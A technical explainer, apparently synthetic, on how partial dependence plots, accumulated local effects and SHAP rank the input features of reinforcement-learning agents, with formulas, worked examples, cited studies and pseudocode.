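# Agreement between PDP, ALE and SHAP on which features a trained agent uses

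## The three methods and what each says about an agent

Partial dependence plots (PDP), accumulated local effects (ALE) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are three methods for describing how a machine-learning model's output depends on its inputs. They were designed for prediction models, such as one that estimates a house's price from its age and number of rooms. They work equally well on a reinforcement-learning agent, which has learned by trial and error which actions to take, because the user only has to feed in inputs and do arithmetic on the outputs, without access to the model's internals.

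Each method also ranks the inputs by influence. If the three rankings for one agent match, that is some reason to trust them. If they differ, someone has to work out why before relying on any of them. No published study appears to have run all three methods on a single agent throughout its training, so the evidence on their agreement comes from proofs, measurements on prediction models, and studies that applied only one or two of the methods to agents.

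### The agent as a function

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the basic cycle of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then arrives in a new state and collects a reward. Over many steps, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as large as possible. A state consists of features, which are named numbers such as a speed or an angle. Some agents see only part of the state, called an observation, and their features are the numbers in that observation.

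A policy maps each state either to one action or to a probability for every available action. PDP, ALE and SHAP each explain a single number, so the user has to choose one. It could be the probability of a particular action, its logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability), or the mean of a continuous action such as a steering torque. The chosen number is called the policy output, $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ lists the agent's $p$ features. The methods treat the agent as a function that takes $p$ numbers and returns one, ignoring the reward, the training algorithm and the layers of the network.

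A neural-network policy contains no rule that a person could read, but ranking its features gives a quick check against what people already know about the task. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes an agent that balances and steers a simulated bicycle. The researchers saved the state at every step of a slalom and computed SHAP values for each one. The roll angle, which measures how far the bicycle leans, ranked first, and one entry of the vector that previews the path ranked second, which is about what a cyclist would expect. If the roll angle had ranked last, either the agent or the method would have needed checking.

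A feature ranking can concern one state or the whole policy. Saulières, drawing on earlier surveys, calls an explanation local if it accounts for the agent's choice in a single state and global if it describes the policy overall. The two can differ a good deal. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) gives a driving example, in which the aim is to explain the agent's performance rather than its policy output. A human in the road may matter a great deal in the few states where the car has to brake, while road markings contribute a little in very many states. PDP, ALE and SHAP all average local quantities into global ones, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) sets this out in a common notation. The methods average different quantities, which causes most of the problems described later.

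### From single-state curves to a partial dependence plot

For one saved state of the bicycle agent, we can vary the roll angle over a grid of values, hold every other feature fixed, and record the policy output at each value. The resulting curve shows how the steering command would change if the bicycle leaned more or less. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) named this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. With $n$ saved states, each feature has $n$ such curves.

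The PDP is their average, point by point. It is the older of the two ideas: Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, defined partial dependence while looking for ways to interpret models made of many small decision trees, and he remarked that it would serve for any black-box model, neural networks included. For feature $j$ at the value $v$,

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = E\left[f(v, X_{-j})\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right).$$

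Here $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for all the features of the $i$-th state except feature $j$. The method sets feature $j$ to $v$ in every saved state, runs the policy on the altered states, and averages the outputs, then repeats this for each value of $v$. Friedman took the states from a model's training data, but an agent has no fixed dataset of that kind, so someone has to decide which states to collect.

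When feature $j$ acts separately from the others, that is, when $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, all the ICE curves are parallel and the PDP has their common shape. But averaging the curves can hide an effect that depends on another feature. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of an outcome equal to $0.2x_1 - 5x_2$ plus noise, with a further $10x_2$ added whenever $x_3$ is zero or more. The slope on $x_2$ is $-5$ in about half of the cases and $+5$ in the others. They fitted a boosted-tree model to these data, and its PDP for $x_2$ was nearly flat, which would make $x_2$ look unimportant, although the individual ICE curves rose or fell steeply.

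### Accumulated local effects

Overwriting a feature can also produce states that never occur. Even if a robot's speed and its wheel rotation rate always rise together, a PDP for speed will include states with high speed and motionless wheels. The agent was not trained on such states, so its output there may be close to arbitrary. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed ALE to avoid this problem. Later papers usually cite the 2020 version by Apley and Zhu.

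The obvious repair would be to average $f$ only over states in which feature $j$ really does lie near $v$. Both Friedman and Apley considered that and rejected it. Take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2$, with $x_2$ tending to rise when $x_1$ rises. An average of this kind picks up the change in $x_2^2$ along with the change in $x_1$ and credits all of it to $x_1$. Apley's solution was to average differences in output in place of the outputs themselves:

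$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j} \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz - c,$$

where $z_0$ lies at the bottom of the feature's range and the constant $c$ centres the curve on zero. In practice nobody needs the derivative or the integral. The estimate goes as follows:

1. Cut the range of feature $j$ into $K$ intervals with boundaries $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. Apley places the boundaries at quantiles, so that every interval holds roughly the same number of states.
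2. For each state in an interval, compute the policy output twice, once with feature $j$ at the interval's upper boundary and once at its lower boundary, leaving the other features alone. Subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains $v$.
5. Subtract a constant so that the finished curve has mean zero over the saved states.

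Before the centring of step 5, the formula is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_j^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1}, z_k]} \left[ f\left(z_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right) - f\left(z_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right) \right],$$

with $n_k$ the number of states in interval $k$ and $k(v)$ the interval where $v$ falls. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, call the difference for one state the instance effect, the average over an interval the bin effect, and the running total the global effect. Each state moves only as far as the edges of its own interval, so it stays close to something the agent has really met. They add a caution: with few intervals, and therefore wide ones, the moves become large and the unrealistic states return.

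Gkolemis and colleagues use a function solvable by hand to show how much the PDP and ALE curves can differ. The output equals $1 - x_1 - x_2$ when $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, and zero otherwise. The feature $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The ALE curve for $x_1$ falls with slope $-1$ until $x_1 = 0.5$ and is flat afterwards, which is the true effect of $x_1$ along the states that exist. The PDP is $(1-x_1)^2/2$, a smooth curve that keeps falling until $x_1 = 1$, because its average includes pairs such as $(0.8, 0.1)$ that never occur. By symmetry, $x_2$ has the same two curves as $x_1$, so the two features are tied under both methods, even though the methods give different shapes for the effect.

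ALE also takes less computation than a PDP. It requires $2n$ evaluations of the policy per feature, regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP on a grid of $K$ values requires $K \times n$. With $K = 50$, the PDP takes 25 times as many evaluations, which matters when repeating the analysis on dozens of saved copies of an agent.

In this report, "ALE" means accumulated local effects. In reinforcement learning, it more often means the Arcade Learning Environment, an unrelated collection of Atari 2600 games on which researchers train and test agents. A search for "ALE" together with "agent" will therefore mostly return results about the games.

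### SHAP values

At the local stage, SHAP gives each feature one number in each state rather than a curve. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the policy output in that state and the average policy output.

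To divide the gap, one needs the output that a partial team would earn. Let $v_x(S)$ be the expected policy output when only the features in the set $S$ are known and have their values from state $x$. For the remaining features the computation draws values from a stock of background data, either without regard to the known features (marginal SHAP) or in keeping with them (conditional SHAP). The SHAP value of feature $j$ is then

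$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!} \left[ v_x(S \cup \{j\}) - v_x(S) \right].$$

When the features are revealed one at a time, the change in expected output when feature $j$ appears can depend on the order. The SHAP value $\phi_j(x)$ is the mean of this change over all possible orders.

The SHAP values of one state add up exactly to the gap, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature receive zero, and that a feature's value never fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are present. They show that only Shapley values meet all three conditions, but this result assumes a given way of handling absent features, which must still be chosen. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley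 Values* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that reads a direction and a distance off a road sign and turns right. If a partly informed vehicle would go by direction alone, direction gets all the credit. If either a distance of 10 miles or a direction of right would be enough to make it turn right, the two features share the credit equally, even though the turn is the same in both cases.

Computing exact Shapley values for one state requires averaging over possible inputs for each of the $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features (*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Four features have 16 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so most people estimate the values, either by sampling feature orders or with Kernel SHAP, a weighted linear regression that Lundberg and Lee designed for this purpose.

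The usual step from local to global is to average the absolute values over the saved states:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\phi_j\left(x^{(i)}\right)\right|.$$

The bicycle study ranked its features this way. Without the absolute values, a feature that raises the output in half of the states and lowers it in the other half would score about zero. PDP and ALE curves need an extra step to give one number per feature, such as measuring how far each curve moves up and down.

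SHAP and the PDP both use partial dependence. Herbinger and colleagues point out that SHAP's $v_x(S)$ is typically a partial dependence function of the features in $S$. When only one feature is known, this function's value is the height of that feature's PDP at the feature's current value.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent's policy takes two features and outputs $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$. Across states, the features are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

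The PDP for $x_1$ at the value $v$ is $2v + E[X_2] = 2v$, a straight line with slope 2. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives slope 1. ALE gives the same lines. Moving $x_1$ from the bottom of an interval to the top changes the output by twice the interval's width, whatever $x_2$ is, and adding up these changes gives slope 2.

Now take the state $(1, 3)$, where the output is 5. With no features known, the expected output is 0. With only $x_1$ known it is 2, with only $x_2$ known it is 3, and with both it is 5. Revealing $x_1$ first adds 2, and revealing it second also adds $5 - 3 = 2$, so its SHAP value is 2. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is 3 in either order. The two sum to 5, as local accuracy requires. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models with independent features: the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from its own mean, here $2 \times (1 - 0)$ and $1 \times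 (3 - 0)$. (They print the model's constant term as the base value. That is right for features with mean zero, as here; otherwise one must add each weight times its feature's mean.)

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the PDP | 2 | 1 |
| Slope of the ALE curve | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP value at the state (1, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value over all states | 1.60 | 0.80 |

So $x_2$ correctly ranks first in this state and second overall. A slope measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the feature. A SHAP value in this example is the height of the feature's line at the feature's value in that state, and 3 is an unusually high value of $x_2$. Averaged over states, $|\phi_1|$ is $2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 1.60, and $|\phi_2|$ is half that, which is the same order as the slopes. The local order contradicts the global one whenever $|x_2| > 2|x_1|$, and for independent standard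 normal features this happens in about 30 per cent of states. Someone who explains a single decision with SHAP and then compares the result with a PDP may report a difference between one state and the average as a disagreement between methods.

### Order, level and change over training

PDP, ALE and SHAP can agree in several senses, which people often confuse. They can agree on the order of the features, or on the level, meaning the absolute size of the scores. If one method scores two features at 2 and 1 and another scores them at 20 and 10, the order is the same but the levels differ by a factor of ten.

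Two methods can rank features in the same order throughout training and still disagree about how the agent changed. Suppose that between an early and a late copy of an agent, the leading feature's score rises from 4 to 6 under one method and falls from 5 to 3 under another, while the runner-up stays at 1 under both. Both methods give the same order for each copy, but they disagree about whether the agent came to depend more on its leading feature. Two methods that rank the features differently may also both show the same feature gaining.

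Studies of agents have shown that feature importance changes during training. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) plots SHAP values over 50 episodes of a pole-balancing task. The values fluctuate early on, and then the pole angle becomes dominant. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compares two training stages of an agent that controls industrial air compressors. After five training iterations, the level of one compressor had the largest mean absolute SHAP value, whereas pressure and the first demand forecast led in the well-trained agent. The paper goes too far in describing the early ranking as incorrect, because SHAP describes the agent, not the task, and a barely trained agent may really respond most to that compressor. Computing a PDP and an ALE curve for the agent at that early stage would have been one way to check.

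## Choosing what to explain and computing the scores

Comparing the three rankings makes sense only if all three methods explain the same output on the same states, so the policy output and the sample of states must be chosen first. SHAP then needs background data, PDP needs a grid, and ALE needs a set of intervals. Each method's results must also be reduced to one score per feature.

### The policy output

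For discrete actions, the main candidates are an action's logit $z_a$ and its probability, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$.

The probability of an action describes what the agent will actually do, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* uses it to explain discrete actions. Unlike SHAP values for logits, SHAP values for probabilities also average across policies. If an agent follows one policy 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, its SHAP values for an action are the same 70:30 mix of the two policies' SHAP values, given the same background data.

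Probabilities can be a poor choice of output to explain because they flatten out near 0 and 1. With two actions, a small change in the gap between the logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If an agent is nearly certain in most states, its effect curves will be flat there, and the feature ranking will depend on the few states where the agent is less certain. A histogram of the probabilities will show this problem, because the values pile up near 0 and 1.

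Logits do not flatten out, but a single logit can mislead because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises every logit by 3 affects no decision, yet all three methods give it a high score. Explaining the difference between two actions' logits, or the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$ of one action, avoids this problem. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) allows either the probability or the log-odds as a classifier's output. A feature that ranks high for the single logit but low for the log-odds was moving all the logits together.

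Whether the features interact also depends on whether we explain the log-odds or the probability. Suppose the log-odds are $2x_1 + x_2$, which is additive. The probability is not additive, because the effect of $x_1$ on it depends on how close $x_2$ has already brought it to 0 or 1.

Whichever output is explained, it must refer to the same action in every state. "The probability of the action taken" is a different function whenever the agent takes a different action, so a PDP that averages over states with different actions has no clear meaning.

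For continuous actions, the usual output to explain is the mean action. The mean captures all of the behaviour if actions come from a normal distribution with a fixed variance. If the network also sets the variance, a feature that affects only the variance will score zero. Many simulators also clip torque or thrust at a limit, which flattens the output again, so one should record whether the output is the value before or after clipping.

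### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many agents also estimate the return, which is the total reward still to come. PDP, ALE and SHAP can be applied to this estimate as easily as to a logit, but they then show which features affect the predicted return rather than the choice of action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* presents SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework that separates what the agent does in a state (behaviour) from what follows, such as the expected return (outcomes), and from estimates of those outcomes (predictions).

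The road-sign example, extended to a second sign, shows how far the three can differ. A car meets a first sign reading "right, 10 miles" and turns right, then meets a second reading "left, 2 miles" and turns left. It loses 1 point per turn and gains 10 on arrival, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first sign would have led to the goal by a route of equal length, whereas a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. Either feature is enough to tell the two signs apart, so the two again share the credit equally. Each feature gets:

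| | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (expected return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second sign | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first sign, the features determine which way the car turns but do not affect the return, and they lower the estimate from its average of 8.5 to 8. At the second sign, a car that could read neither feature would turn at random, and its expected return would be 4 instead of 9. The two features' scores add up to this difference of 5.

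PDP and ALE can explain an agent's behaviour or its predictions, because each of these is a function that can be evaluated on altered inputs. Explaining outcomes also requires the environment. SVERL, for example, computes the expected return of an agent that acts on partial information whenever it visits the state being explained and on full information everywhere else. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues considered explaining the return of a whole episode but put it off because of the computation required.

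To learn which features an agent uses when it acts, one should explain its actions rather than its value estimate. A clock that counts down to the end of an episode may dominate the value estimate without ever changing an action. Q-learning agents need particular care because they have no separate policy network. They estimate a return for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate predicts a return, but the choice between two actions depends on the difference between their estimates.

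### The states

The natural choice is to explain the observations the agent encounters when it runs. SVERL weights states by how often the agent visits them, and saving observations from many episodes approximates those weights. Consecutive observations are nearly identical, so 1,000 steps from one episode carry much less information than 1,000 steps drawn at random from many. Engelhardt and colleagues explained 1,000 states drawn from multiple evaluation episodes.

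The states a skilled agent visits can cover only a narrow range. Suppose a pole-balancing agent outputs $10 \times \text{angle} + \text{position}$, and balances so well that the angle has a standard deviation of 0.05, while the position has a standard deviation of 1. The angle then contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 to the output and the position contributes 1, so position ranks first under all three methods. This ranking is correct for normal running but would mislead anyone who wants to know how the agent recovers from a shove. Explaining recovery requires states from disturbed episodes, preferably scored separately so that the two sets of results don't mix.

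Two checks catch most bad samples. A histogram of each feature shows whether it varies enough, since no method can give a high score to a feature that hardly varies in the sample. The other check is to split the sample in half by episode and compare the feature rankings from each half. A random split would put nearly identical states in both halves and make the ranking look more stable than it is. Studies of training also require a choice between scoring every checkpoint on the same reference states and scoring each on its own on-policy states, which affects how to interpret a change in the scores.

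### Background data for SHAP

For each state, Kernel SHAP draws many subsets of features, fills in the features outside each subset from the background data, and runs the policy on these mixed inputs. It then regresses the policy's output on which features were in the subset. The coefficients are the SHAP values, so they depend on both the agent and the background data.

SVERL mainly uses conditional rather than marginal SHAP, because marginal SHAP mixes feature values from different states, and the resulting inputs may match no valid state, which makes the output hard to interpret. It also proves that, among all policies that see only the known features, the conditional average is the closest to the full policy in mean squared error. Zhu and Apley object that conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model never uses. SVERL responds that trained networks rarely ignore any input completely.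 Conditional SHAP also requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, so marginal SHAP is the easier starting point for a comparison with PDP.

Engelhardt and colleagues tested how much background data SHAP needs to explain an agent, using six simulated control tasks in which the agent lands a spacecraft or moves one of five kinds of jointed robot. They ran each trained agent for ten episodes, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to between 1 and 1,000 background states, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. They computed SHAP values for the same 1,000 states each time, repeated every run five times, and used the values computed with 1,000 background states as the reference. They measured error as the root mean squared difference from that reference,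 in units of the standard deviation of the action.

With random sampling, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of background states, as it does for any average of independent draws. Clustering gave smaller errors. The errors below, for ten background states, come from the power laws that Engelhardt and colleagues fitted to their measurements:

| Task | Features | Action dimensions | Error with 10 random states | Error with 10 cluster centres |
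|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

They conclude that five or more background states are enough, because the error is then well below the spread of the SHAP values. Clustering took at most tens of seconds, while the SHAP computation sometimes took hours.

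Five is probably too few for a ranking. An error that is small relative to the overall spread can still swap two features with similar scores, and Ant has 27 features to rank. The reference also came from the same ten episodes, so the experiment measures how quickly the values settle but cannot show whether those episodes were the right ones to use. Cluster centres can also give on-off features impossible values, such as a foot 40 per cent in contact with the ground.

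Background data from the wrong states can badly distort the scores. For example, if the output is $2x_1$ and $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, suitable background data give a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.60. With a single background state at $x_1 = 2$, every SHAP value becomes $2(x_1 - 2)$, and the mean absolute value rises to 4.03 for the same agent. For an additive function, a feature's signed SHAP values should average to about zero over the explained states, so an average far from zero is a warning sign. When comparing SHAP with PDP, it is best to draw the background data from the states that the PDP averages over, so that both methods fill in the other features from the same source.

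### The grid and the ALE intervals

A PDP needs a grid of feature values at which to evaluate the curve. Evenly spaced values give a tidy plot but put many evaluations at values the agent rarely encounters. Quantiles place more of the grid where the agent's states are concentrated, and they can also serve as the ALE interval boundaries, so that both curves use the same grid. A grid that is too coarse can miss a threshold, such as the gap to the car in front below which the agent brakes. Doubling the number of grid values and recomputing the score usually reveals this.

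For ALE, the number of intervals matters more. Narrow intervals give noisy averages because each average uses only the states inside its interval, and the running total carries that noise along the curve. Wide intervals smooth over real bends. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where no equal-width division works. It uses 60 samples of a feature between −0.5 and 0.5, most in the lower half of the range. The feature's true effect follows a sine curve in the lower half and is flat in the upper half. Five equal intervals were too wide to capture the sine curve, and fifty gave estimates that were too noisy everywhere.

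RHALE (Robust and Heterogeneity-aware ALE) chooses intervals of varying width. It computes the slope of the output with respect to the feature at every state, then looks for the boundaries that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(1 - \alpha \frac{n_k}{n}\right) \hat{\sigma}_k^2 \,(z_k - z_{k-1}),$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_k^2$ is the variance of the slopes in interval $k$, which holds $n_k$ of the $n$ states. Slopes vary within an interval for two reasons: the other features differ from state to state, and the feature's own average effect changes along the interval. The first part adds up to the same total wherever the boundaries lie, so minimising the sum reduces the second part, which is the error. The factor in brackets favours wide intervals when the errors are similar. Typical settings are $\alpha = 0.2$ and at least $n/20$ states per interval. In the sine example, RHALE put six intervals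 on the curved half and one on the flat half.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Apley's quantile boundaries because they prevent nearly empty intervals, although they ignore the curve's shape. RHALE also needs derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere if the agent's output is a hard choice between actions. ALE's ordinary differences would still detect the jump from one action to another. Rerunning RHALE on every checkpoint also moves the boundaries, which may cause some of the change in a score. Quantile intervals are simpler for a first comparison, and RHALE can serve as a check on features whose scores shift when the number of intervals changes.

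### One score per feature

A flat effect curve means that the feature has no average effect, so a natural score is how much the curve varies. Greenwell and colleagues (2018) proposed a score of this kind for the PDP: the standard deviation of the curve. Zhu and Apley define the ALE counterpart as the variance of the ALE curve over the data, and they report its square root, which is in the same units as the output. The two curve scores are

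$$I_j^{\mathrm{PDP}} = \operatorname{sd}_i\!\left[\mathrm{PD}_j\!\left(x_j^{(i)}\right)\right], \qquad I_j^{\mathrm{ALE}} = \operatorname{sd}_i\!\left[\mathrm{ALE}_j\!\left(x_j^{(i)}\right)\right],$$

where $\operatorname{sd}_i$ is the standard deviation over the saved states. The SHAP score is the mean absolute SHAP value, as before. A standard deviation and a mean absolute value differ in size even for identical effects, so the levels will not match. Zhu and Apley average squared SHAP values in their own comparisons, which removes this particular difference.

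The standard deviation should be computed over the states rather than over an evenly spaced grid, because the grid gives rare extreme values as much weight as common ones and can reverse a ranking. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 1.2x_2$, where both features have standard deviation 1, $x_1$ is normal and $x_2$ is uniform. Over the states, the PDP scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 1.2 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first. On evenly spaced grids that cover $x_1$ from −3 to 3 and $x_2$ over its full range, the scores are about 1.73 and 1.2, so $x_1$ ranks first.

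Zhu and Apley also offer a score that includes interactions. They keep the differences within each interval separate rather than averaging them, join them across intervals into many curves, and take the variance over all the curves. The simplest method joins differences by rank, linking the smallest in each interval, then the next smallest, and so on. This inflates the score when the model's output is jagged, so another version joins differences from states whose other features are similar. In a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the working-day feature scored 0.09 on the ordinary measure and 0.56 on the score that includes interactions, moving from fifth place to second, because working days change the effect of the hour. It ranked fourth on their SHAP score. A study that reports "ALE importance" therefore has to specify which measure it used.

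### Several actions and groups of features

An agent that moves a robot may set eight torques at once, and each has its own ranking. In the Swimmer task, Engelhardt and colleagues found that the sideways speed of the robot's tip had the biggest effect on the first rotor and only a marginal effect on the second. To get one score per feature, they divide the mean absolute SHAP value for each action by that action's standard deviation and average the results over the $A$ actions:

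$$I_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} \frac{I_{j,a}}{\sigma_a}.$$

Without the division by $\sigma_a$, the action with the widest range would dominate. The same formula works for PDP and ALE scores, as long as all three methods use the same $\sigma_a$. It suits torques better than action probabilities, because an action whose probability hardly ever changes would count as much as one the agent uses constantly. In either case, the absolute values must be taken before averaging. Action probabilities sum to one, so a feature's signed SHAP values sum to zero across the actions.

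Cancellation also matters when several features belong together, such as the sine and cosine of one angle, or the same reading at successive time steps. Suppose an agent receives its current position, $x_1$, and its position one step earlier, $x_2$, and outputs $10(x_1 - x_2)$, which responds to speed. Both features have mean zero. In a state with $x_1 = 0.52$ and $x_2 = 0.50$, the marginal SHAP values are 5.2 and −5.0. The sum of their absolute values, 10.2, measures how much the two inputs contribute separately, while the absolute value of their sum, 0.2, measures their net effect. The second is the better measure of how much the position readings matter as a group. The sum of absolute values also tends to grow with the number of features in the group, so a reading stacked over ten time steps can outrank a single input just because it is split into ten features.

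For PDP and ALE, the equivalent is to add the centred curves of the group's members at each state and take the standard deviation of the total. Adding the members' separate scores would repeat the 10.2 mistake. Another option for SHAP is to treat the group as one feature from the start, adding or removing its members together. This can give a different answer from summing afterwards. If the output is a product of three independent features with mean zero, each feature gets a third of the credit. Two of them therefore sum to two thirds, but they get half if they are treated as one feature.

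### The procedure in pseudocode

The steps below compute the three scores for one policy output, using quantile boundaries and marginal SHAP. The earlier worked example, $2x_1 + x_2$, is a useful test before running them on an agent. The scores should be close to (2, 1) for both PDP and ALE, and (1.60, 0.80) for SHAP.

```
input:  f   one policy output, with the action held fixed
        X   n saved states with p features, drawn from many episodes
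        B   background data, drawn from X
        K   number of intervals

for each feature j:
    z = quantiles of X[:, j] at 0, 1/K, ..., 1, without duplicates

    for each boundary k:
        pd[k] = mean over all i of f(X[i] with feature j = z[k])
    PDP_score[j] = sd over i of pd, interpolated at X[i, j]

    ale[0] = 0
    for each interval k = 1, 2, ...:
        d = mean over states i in interval k of
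              f(X[i] with feature j = z[k]) - f(X[i] with feature j = z[k-1])
        ale[k] = ale[k-1] + d
    ALE_score[j] = sd over i of ale, interpolated at X[i, j]

phi = kernel_shap(f, explain = X, background = B)
for each feature j:
    SHAP_score[j] = mean over i of |phi[i, j]|

return PDP_score, ALE_score, SHAP_score
```

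## Why absolute importance levels differ

PDP and ALE give the test function $2x_1 + x_2$ higher scores than SHAP does, even though all three methods recover the same two straight lines. The scores differ because the PDP and ALE scores are standard deviations, while the SHAP score is a mean absolute value. A change of units, a different grid or a nearly constant policy can also raise or lower a score. Starting with functions on which the three methods must agree helps separate these causes from real disagreement.

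### Additive functions

Suppose the policy output is additive in feature $j$, so that $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, where $h$ may include interactions among the other features. Let $\bar{g}$ be the average of $g(x_j)$ over the states.

- **PDP.** Averaging over the states turns $h$ into a constant, so $\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = g(v) + E[h(X_{-j})]$. Centring the curve leaves $g(v) - \bar{g}$.
- **ALE.** The derivative with respect to feature $j$ is $g'(x_j)$ whatever the other features are. Integrating it gives $g(v) - g(z_0)$, and centring again leaves $g(v) - \bar{g}$.
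- **Marginal SHAP.** Revealing feature $j$ replaces $\bar{g}$ with $g(x_j)$ and changes nothing else, whichever features are already known. Every term in the SHAP formula is therefore $g(x_j) - \bar{g}$, and so is their weighted average.

None of these steps assumes that the features are independent, so the result also holds for correlated features. It fails for conditional SHAP when features are correlated, because knowing the value of one feature changes the distribution of the others. For example, suppose $f(x) = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.9. Zhu and Apley's formulas give conditional SHAP values with a root mean square of 0.63 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$, although $f$ does not contain $x_2$, whereas marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0.

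*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proved the match between SHAP and the PDP for models built from many decision trees, then illustrated it on about 82,000 synthetic insurance claims. In the first model, each tree split only once, which rules out interactions, and the SHAP values ran parallel to the PDPs. The second model allowed interactions among eight of its ten features. The SHAP values of the two additive features still ran parallel to their PDPs, while those of the other eight scattered vertically.

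*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that marginal SHAP recovers the separate functions of any additive model. In a simple example, Kernel SHAP with its default settings gave values that almost exactly matched the model's own curve, so estimation added little error.

These results suggest a quick check, which is to plot each feature's SHAP values against the feature and overlay the centred PDP and ALE curves. If the points and curves coincide, the methods describe the same effect, and any difference in importance level comes from how importance is scored. A neural network may fail this check even if it is nearly additive on the states its agent visits, because PDP and marginal SHAP also evaluate it on unrealistic feature combinations.

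### Standard deviation and mean absolute value

After centring, each method gives one number $e_i$ for feature $j$ in state $i$. For PDP and ALE, this is the height of the curve, and for SHAP it is the SHAP value. The standard deviation is the square root of the average of $e_i^2$, and the mean absolute value is the average of $|e_i|$. The mean absolute value never exceeds the standard deviation, and the two are equal only when every $e_i$ has the same size. Squaring gives large effects extra weight, so the gap is widest for features that matter far more in some states than in others.

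| Effect | Mean absolute value ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Linear, feature is 0 or 1 equally often | 1.00 |
| Linear, uniform feature | 0.87 |
| Linear, normal feature | 0.80 |
| Square of a standard normal feature | 0.68 |
| Linear, feature is 1 in 5% of states and 0 otherwise | 0.44 |

The ratio depends on the distribution of the feature's effect, which can differ from the distribution of the feature itself. If a simulator clips a torque so hard that it nearly always equals its upper or lower limit, a normally distributed feature that controls the torque can have a ratio close to 1.

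For the first three rows, the choice of statistic rarely changes the ranking. Their ratios differ by a factor of at most 1.25, so two such features can swap places only if their standard deviations are within about 25 per cent of each other. Rare features can swap places with others even when their standard deviations differ by much more.

### A rare feature with a large effect

Suppose an agent's braking command is $f(x) = A + 6B$. Feature $A$ is a standard normal reading, such as the car's speed relative to its usual value. Feature $B$ is a warning flag, equal to 1 in 5 per cent of states and 0 otherwise. The average of $6B$ is 0.3, so the centred effect of $B$ is 5.7 when the flag is on and −0.3 when it is off. Its two scores are

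$$\sqrt{0.05 \times 5.7^2 + 0.95 \times 0.3^2} = 1.31, \qquad 0.05 \times 5.7 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.57.$$

| Score | $A$ | $B$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (usual for PDP and ALE) | 1.00 | 1.31 | $B$ |
| Mean absolute value (usual for SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.57 | $A$ |

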